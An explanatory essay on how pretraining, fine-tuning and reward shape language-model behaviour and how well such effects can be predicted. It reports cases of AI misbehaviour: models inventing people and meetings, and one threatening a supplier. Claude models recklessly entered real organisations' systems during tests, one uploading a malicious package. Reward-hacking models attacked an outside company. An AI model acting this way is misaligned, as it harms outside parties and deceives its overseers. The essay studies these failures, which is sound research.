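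That reward applied only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. Yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without the Nerdy prompt. This could happen if training adds the same amount to a token's score (the raw number behind its probability) in every context, which multiplies small probabilities by about the same factor. For example, if goblins went from appearing in 1 in 100 Nerdy answers to 3 in 100, they would also go from 1 in 10,000 other answers to about 3 in 10,000.

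The habit could also spread through supervised fine-tuning, because OpenAI reuses some of its models' answers as training examples. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy personality. Its training had started before OpenAI discovered the cause, so the increase may have come from the reward, the copied examples or both. As with sycophancy, someone comparing training stages could attribute the goblins to imitation and overlook the earlier reward that put them in the data.

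The explanation of the goblin habit has better evidence than the one for GPT-4o because it is based on comparing answers to the same task and tracking the habit through training. But it lacks a comparison with a model trained without the reward, and it doesn't explain why the reward favoured goblins.

### Echoes of human text

The case with the best-documented source in pretraining data involves an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic never released. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4, the snapshot sometimes referred to Jones Foods, a chicken producer. In one example, a user asked the model how it was, and its private reasoning listed instructions to dismiss concerns about animal welfare and put the company's interests first.

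Jones Foods came from a fictional scenario in an earlier Anthropic experiment. The pretraining data included about 150,000 transcripts from that experiment, without the instructions that set up the fiction. A model has to fill in the missing background to predict such a transcript well, and the snapshot did the same in new conversations. It did so most often when a prompt used the transcripts' unusual layout or raised animal welfare. The distinctive name and the matching triggers leave little doubt that the transcripts caused the behavior. Someone without access to the data might have mistaken the same output for evidence of a hidden goal.

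Anthropic has no comparable explanation for a Claude model that described itself as human. *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with help from the evaluation company Andon Labs. On 31 March, the model referred to a conversation with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, the model threatened to find another restocking service. It also claimed to have signed the contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

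The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie" (quoted in The Decoder). Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes, and it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting, which never took place, where the team told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. After passing this explanation on to employees, it went back to running the shop.

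The episode's content is easy to connect with human text. The model was told in its instructions that it owned a vending machine and had a home office, and almost every business owner in the pretraining data is a person. After a claim to have signed a contract in person, a human is also the more likely author of the text that follows. Under the persona selection model, this would be a slide from the Assistant into another character.

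None of this explains why the episode happened when it did. The same instructions also called the model a digital agent, and Anthropic describes only one such episode in the month. The company notes that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, for instance that the model was told it was using email when it was really using Slack, but says it does not understand what triggered the confusion.

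OpenAI's reasoning model o3 made similar claims in much shorter exchanges. The research group Transluce reported that a pre-release version claimed to have run code on its own laptop. The model also told a user that it had needed a weekend to read some documents, though reading them had taken it 36 seconds. Such slowness is unlikely to please anyone, so the claim looks less like an attempt to win approval than like something a person given the same task might truthfully say.

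Reward could still have contributed. If a grader gives more credit to answers that sound checked, training will favour claims of checking, whether or not they are true. The model also invented things other than details of a human life. *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, by thezvi, quotes a user who complained that o3 kept slipping made-up information into email drafts. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to compare versions of o3 from before and after reinforcement learning.

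### Two copies of Claude in conversation

The Claude 4 system card also describes experiments in which Anthropic had two copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other with almost no instructions except that they were free to do as they liked. In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by the thirtieth turn most conversations had reached themes of cosmic unity. Some ended in Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages.

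In 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average. Emoji use was much less even. A spiral emoji averaged 15 uses per conversation, but one conversation contained 2,725 of them, about nine-tenths of the total.

These were staged conversations rather than ordinary use. Claude also reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of interactions where an automated tester gave it specific tasks or roles, some of them harmful. Anthropic calls the pattern unexpected and says it emerged without intentional training.

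Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish offer a tentative explanation in the interview *Claude Finds God*. Bowman thinks that fine-tuning taught Claude to take conversations in a warm, curious and open-hearted direction, and that two copies amplify this tendency in each other. If each turn made the tone 10 percent more effusive than the last, it would be about twice as effusive after 7 turns and about 17 times as effusive after 30. A human user would usually bring the tone back to normal.

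The interviewer Clara Collier objected that a process like this should become more and more manic, whereas the conversations eventually calm down. Fish agreed that simple reinforcement should lead to ever deeper philosophy instead of distinct phases. He was also surprised that the copies nearly always drifted in this one direction.

A detail in the system card suggests that the set-up is partly responsible. When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, with the usual philosophy and gratitude but without the spiritual material. The longer conversations thus ran well past the point where Claude would have stopped. People seldom write twenty more messages after saying goodbye, so the training data contain few examples of that situation, and blessings followed by silence may be a natural way to continue. This is conjecture, and it would not explain why Claude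 brings up consciousness so early.

Comparing successive Claude models doesn't settle the matter either. Bowman points out that they differ in pretraining data, fine-tuning and the weight given to each part of the fine-tuning, so the comparison is far from controlled. Running the same open-ended conversation with versions of a single model saved after each training stage would be more informative.

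### Claude in real outside systems

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access enabled. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

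Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covered the first three incidents. The company considered them closer to operational failures at the time, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. On 9 September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on the model's own statements.

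The new assessment attributes the behavior to two faults in the models. The first is what Anthropic calls biased reasoning: the models interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The second is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with Mythos 5. When the transcript was edited to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw single results from the incident, without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

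The other incidents fit this description less well. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but wrongly treated it as part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped as soon as it identified its mistake, but in most replays from that point it continued.

Anthropic notes that many of its training tasks are simulated, so some tendency for a model to assume it is in a simulation would be reasonable. If a model has encountered a thousand simulated systems for every real one, and then sees evidence that is 50 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, the odds still favour a simulation by 20 to 1. But if Mythos 5 had been acting on that estimate, clearer evidence should have changed its actions more than it did.

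Anthropic also searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Milder forms, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed, appeared in 2 to 4 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes. They did not become more common during training, which suggests that the tasks weren't directly rewarding them.

Anthropic probably made Mythos 5 worse by releasing a version trained without a set of impossible tasks. Each task had a legitimate obstacle that made it impossible, and the model earned reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic had also trained a version on these tasks, but released the other partly because employees found it more usable. In a later experiment, Anthropic started from a checkpoint midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning and used more of this training. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale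 from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased, fell from 5.2 at the checkpoint to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same checkpoint, scored 4.1.

This is better evidence about a cause than the other company accounts offer, because both versions share a starting point. But the score at that point was already 5.2, so leaving out the tasks left an existing bias uncorrected rather than creating one.

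Biased reasoning alone also cannot explain why Mythos 5 stood out. Claude Opus 4.6 scored worse on the same scale, but it took a severely harmful action in 21 percent of runs in a simulated version of the incident, compared with 82 percent for Mythos 5.

Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason the models differ in how often they try to leave a test environment. In another simulation, a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat for reward attacked an outside company in 38 percent of runs. None of the eight production models in that test did so. The result shows that training a model to cheat can lead to such attacks, but it provides little evidence about the real incident, because Mythos 5 was one of the eight production models.

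Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can check the company's interpretation of the model's behaviour, but they can't check its account of the training in the same way because the training data are secret. The company also agreed to an independent investigation by the evaluator METR, which will have access to employees and to other transcripts.

### From striking cases to rates

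Unusual behaviour attracts attention even when it is extremely rare. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in April 2025. If each had one conversation a week, a behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations would occur 500 times a week, and a few screenshots could make it widely known. An assistant that is slightly too agreeable in a tenth of its answers would affect far more people but might go unnoticed.

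Few of the developers' accounts give the figures needed to tell these situations apart. OpenAI reported that mentions of goblins rose by 175 percent, but not how many answers mentioned them before. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for incidents like the four it disclosed and found no others as severe. That can't be read as a rate of four in 481 million, because few of those transcripts involved a model with both a reason and an opportunity to enter an outside system.

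Developers can get better estimates by replaying ordinary conversations. OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT traffic from users who allow it, having new models answer in past contexts. It measured 20 categories of unwanted behaviour and looked for new kinds of misalignment, but a harmless verbal habit could fall outside both. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's existing tests also missed failures that staff ran into while using a model built for long tasks.

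## Predictions made in advance, and how they fared

Developers mostly test for failures they already expect, so it matters how well people can predict the effects of training. A correct prediction is also better evidence for a theory than an explanation found afterwards, because people can explain almost any result once they know it.

### Predicting mistakes from next-word prediction

The best-known successful predictions concern mistakes on simple tasks. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, argued that anyone who wants to know where a language model will fail should start from the problem it was trained to solve, which is predicting the next word of internet text. Their argument uses Bayes' rule:

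P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

One task was decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The input is the coded message and the output is the decoded sentence. P(output) is how likely that sentence is as ordinary text, and P(input | output) is how likely the coded message is given that sentence. Only one sentence fits a coded message, so P(input | output) should be zero for all the others, and P(output) should not affect the answer.

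A neural network's estimates are seldom exactly zero, however. Suppose the model treats the coded letters as 20-to-1 evidence for "chanted" over "changed", but "changed" is 100 times as likely from the rest of the sentence. The model then rates "changed" as 5 times as likely as "chanted" overall. GPT-4 made this mistake with a sentence about names being "chanted for security reasons".

McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that models would be more accurate when the right answer is likely text, and more accurate on common tasks than on rare ones of equal difficulty, because a model's estimates are noisier where it was trained on few examples. They expected unusual inputs to matter less often, since networks can usually handle new inputs that resemble old ones.

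They tested five assistants on eleven tasks, at a temperature of zero. Some of GPT-4's scores were:

| Task | Easier condition | Harder condition |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | 51% (likely answer) | 13% (unlikely answer) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (likely answer) | 53% (unlikely answer) |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% (likely answer) | 2% (unlikely answer) |
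| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (commonest variant) | 23% (rare variant) |
| Encode in rot-13 | 21% (likely input) | 11% (unlikely input) |

A likely answer had a statistically significant effect in all but two combinations of model and task. In one of those two, the model decoded no messages at all.

Task frequency had an even more striking effect. There are 25 possible shift ciphers, and a person who can decode one by counting through the alphabet can decode them all. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the most common on the web, but under 3 percent with any other shift. Given an uncommon shift, it once replied with "To be or not to be" when the correct answer was a sentence about a university professor. This fits the theory, because a model that can extract almost no information from the coded letters can rely only on P(output), which is high for famous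 quotations.

The prediction about inputs was riskier, and it also held. Unusual inputs made little or no difference on most tasks but a large difference when models had to give a public figure's birthday. A birthday can't be worked out from a name, so the training data must have included information about that particular person.

Some of the tests used models released after the theory was written down. The journal received the researchers' manuscript in December 2023, before the release of Claude 3 and Llama 3. Most of the predictions held for those two models. Among the exceptions, Claude 3 formed acronyms about equally well whether the answer was likely or unlikely, and it could decode some rare shifts, though it still did best with a shift of 13.

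The argument predicts the direction of each effect but not its size, so nobody could have derived the 13 percent from it. It also relies on more than the training objective, because McCoy and colleagues had to count examples in web text to know that rot-13 is a common task and rot-12 a rare one. They also note that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how likely an answer is, so the results do not show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause.

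A perfect imitator might make none of these mistakes, since people who post rot-13 messages presumably encode them correctly. The theory predicts how an imperfect imitator will fall short of its data, and few other theories predict how a model will differ from its demonstrators. It does not establish how far the models differ from people in general, because people also do better on familiar tasks and McCoy and colleagues did not give people the same tests.

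The accuracy figures are now old, and better methods raise them. GPT-4 scored higher when it worked through the ciphers step by step, but it still did better on common tasks and likely answers. The same researchers later tested o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and found the same pattern, though o1 was much more accurate. They also noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it could write and run a program. A deployed assistant that can do this may therefore show little of the weakness, even if its underlying model still has it.

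### Predicting single words

The training objective scores word probabilities directly, so they should be easier to predict than mistakes on a task. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen examined 1,418 saved versions of base models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They recorded the probability each version gave to a particular word in context, using ordinary sentences absent from the models' training data.

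They then tried to reproduce the logarithms of these probabilities from three simple statistics: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context. A weighted sum of the three accounted for up to 98 percent of the variation.

That figure comes from early in training, when a model has learned little more than which words are common and is not yet of much use. The three statistics then fit less well, and the fit falls furthest in the largest models, though after the first steps of training it never drops below 50 percent. The largest models were already outperforming smaller ones on standard benchmarks by then.

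The 98 percent figure is also a description rather than a forecast, because Michaelov and colleagues fitted the weights to each model's own output. Another of their results is closer to a successful prediction. Earlier researchers had found that a small GPT-2 model first follows the frequencies of single words, then of pairs, then of longer sequences. Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in Mamba and RWKV, two other kinds of network that process text quite differently from a transformer.

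They also trained small models of all three kinds on the same text in the same order. From step 80 onwards, the models' word probabilities correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher. So for small models on ordinary sentences, the training objective and the data largely determine the word probabilities, whatever the design of the network.

Predicting how an assistant will behave is harder, partly because a single word can decide whether an answer is harmful. Betley and colleagues tracked emergent misalignment during training using a reply to someone tired of her husband. The reply begins by suggesting that she hire someone, and the next word could be "therapist" or "hitman". A set of statistics could predict 199 words of a 200-word reply perfectly, and so have an excellent average score, but still miss the word that determines whether the reply is harmful.

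Another problem is that the three statistics predict the same reply from the model before and after fine-tuning on insecure code, unless the weight given to each statistic changes. The fine-tuning doesn't change how common "hitman" is in the pretraining data, how often it follows the preceding words, or how close it is in meaning to the context.

### The result that experts did not expect

Emergent misalignment is the clearest case of a behaviour that researchers failed to predict. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising they would find various experimental results. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the respondents rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the praise for Hitler and the hostility to humans. Owain Evans, one of the study's authors, says in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on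 emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the respondents did not know the team already had this result.

The survey is limited evidence about how well experts predict. Evans calls it "a little survey", and a rating of surprise is not a probability, since someone might find a result highly surprising whether they had given it a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand.

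The choice of which results to examine also matters. Suppose researchers run 500 fine-tuning experiments, and experts correctly give each a 2 percent chance of a dramatic side effect. About ten experiments will have one, and each will surprise the experts, although their forecasts were right. A fairer test would cover many data sets chosen without regard to their results. Ye and colleagues tested machine-learning researchers on many data sets, but they had searched for data whose effects are hard to foresee.

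Still, no theory seems to have predicted the results better than the respondents did. Evans knows of no model or argument that predicted this kind of spread, and Betley and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted it. The nearest precursor may be the "Waluigi effect", an informal idea that teaching a model a good character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out. That idea did not single out insecure code as a trigger.

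The imitation objective gave no warning either, because the loss did not score answers to questions about husbands or boredom.

The obvious small trials would have misled a cautious developer. Models trained on only 500 different examples of insecure code showed little misalignment, according to The Decoder. Training a smaller model on all the data would not have helped either, since Betley and colleagues saw almost no effect in GPT-4o-mini and very little in GPT-3.5. They call the misalignment "emergent" partly because one could not have predicted it by extrapolating from weaker models.

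Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand what is wrong with the examples. To see malice in them, a model has to recognize the security hole and notice that the user neither asked for it nor was told about it. If so, data with more obvious harm should affect weaker models too. Training on bad medical, financial and sports advice did misalign much smaller models, but Evans offered the explanation after those results, so they do not test it independently.

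### Explanations that came afterwards

The result seemed less surprising once people knew it. In the published reviews of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues submitted to *Nature*, one referee described the finding as seemingly novel in one round and considered it unsurprising in the next.

The referee did not strictly change position, because novelty and surprise are different things. But the referee's explanation, that narrow training had weakened refusals in general, would have been a poor forecast, because the model still refused most harmful requests.

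Betley and colleagues tested whether the misalignment was a case of grokking, a known process in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has fitted its training data. The two seemed possibly related because the misalignment also appeared only after the training loss had fallen considerably. Earlier work had found grokking less likely without weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small, but when they removed weight decay, the misalignment developed as before. Grokking also typically needs many passes through the data, whereas the misalignment levelled off when training went beyond one pass. Both predictions failed, so they concluded that the two processes are distinct.

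Even the finished experiment was an uncertain basis for predicting the next case. Its comparison model, trained to comply with harmful requests, did not show the same hostility towards ordinary users. That result might have suggested that Anthropic's "helpful-only" models, which are trained to answer everything so that staff can measure what a model without safeguards could do, would be harmless to people with innocent questions. But Evans says these models turned out to have some malicious tendencies that Anthropic had not intended. The details of the training may explain the difference, but nobody knew beforehand which details would matter.

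### Predictions that also use the training data

Stories about AI allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can choose which ones to add to the pretraining data. If an assistant is partly a character that the model learned from text, text about how AI systems behave should shape it. Claude Opus 4 completed a half-sentence about a secret goal with paperclips, which fits this idea, but the connection was noticed only afterward.

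In 2026, Tice and colleagues tested the idea directly by adding accounts of well-behaved or badly behaved AI to the pretraining data. They found that the resulting assistant behaved better or worse accordingly, which they call self-fulfilling alignment or misalignment. Zhang and colleagues, whose own study is about fine-tuning, cite this result as evidence that what a model learns about AI in pretraining still affects its behaviour later.

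The models minimise cross-entropy whichever stories the researchers add, so that objective cannot explain why the resulting assistants differ. Someone would have needed to read the added stories to guess which assistant would behave better. Like McCoy and colleagues' argument, that guess gives the direction of the effect but not its size. It also leaves open how much of the effect would survive the much longer post-training of a commercial assistant.

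Reading the training data is less useful for predicting a new behaviour when the connection between the two is hidden, as with the lists of numbers that passed on a liking for owls. In that case, the useful information was which model had written the lists and whether the student started from the same model.

### Forecasts from inside the original model

Fine-tuning on bad examples affects answers to some questions much more than others, so a useful forecast has to specify which questions will draw harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues scored the harmlessness of answers from 0 to 100. After they trained a Qwen coding model on insecure code, its average score was 74 on one version of a question about making money fast and nearly 100 on some others.

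They asked whether a model's activations contain signs of this before the fine-tuning. They recorded the original model's activations as it read each test question, before it wrote any answer, and measured how strongly these pointed along each of 150 random directions. They then fitted a regression to predict the fine-tuned model's harmlessness scores from these 150 numbers, and checked its predictions on questions not used in the fitting.

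Guessing the average score for every question gave a typical error of 24 to 26.5 points, and the regression reduced this to 16 to 21. The regression did better for a model trained on risky financial advice than for one trained on insecure code. Activations from the base model worked about as well as those from the finished assistant, so the model already had much of the useful information after pretraining.

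The base model's own answers to the questions predicted the later harm much less well than the activations the questions produced. Its harmlessness scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 with those of the fine-tuned models, which corresponds to 9 percent of the variation, while the activations explained 20 to 50 percent.

However, a developer could not make this forecast before training. The regression uses the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so someone has to fine-tune and test the model first. The method could then estimate how the model would answer questions it has not been asked, but developers cannot use it to determine whether a new data set is safe to use.

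The 150 numbers may also reflect little more than a question's subject. Questions about crime probably leave more room for harm than questions about holidays, and a regression on the wording alone might do as well. Comparing the two regressions would show whether the activations add anything. Zhang and colleagues' results also come from three combinations of model, training data and questions, all with Qwen models.

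Li and colleagues' measure of distance from the training prompts had a correlation of −0.73 with harmfulness. It comes closer to a real forecast because it can be computed using only the original model, but it does not account for whether the training answers are good or bad.

Among Zhang and colleagues' runs with different learning-rate schedules, those that reached a lower imitation loss on the bad financial advice also gave less aligned answers to a set of 320 questions, with a correlation of 0.84 between loss and alignment score. For a given model and dataset, a run that imitates bad advice more closely can therefore be expected to behave worse on other subjects. A developer would need some earlier runs to know how much worse, and could not use this relationship to predict that harm would spread beyond financial advice in the first place.

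For several behaviours, the table lists the prediction based on the objective and the information that improved that prediction, or might have improved it if someone had looked. For sycophancy, that information is the difference between the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers.

| Behaviour | What the objective alone predicts | Further information that helps |
|---|---|---|
| A base model's confidence in short answers | It should match the model's accuracy | Whether the model can foresee its answer before it starts writing |
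| Mistakes on ciphers and similar tasks | None from a perfect imitator | How common the task and the right answer are in web text |
| Probabilities of ordinary words | They should approach those in the data | Word and phrase frequencies, or another model trained on the same text |
| Harm on other subjects after narrow fine-tuning | Nothing, since the loss does not score those answers | What the examples imply about the speaker, distance from the training prompts, and test scores on other questions |
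| An assistant's conduct after pretraining on stories about AI | Nothing about which way it will shift | Whether the AI in the stories behaves well or badly |
| A student model's liking for owls after training on numbers | Only that it will write similar numbers | Which model wrote the numbers, and whether the student started from the same one |
| Giving up correct answers after preference training | Nothing, since this stage has a different objective | How often the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers give way |
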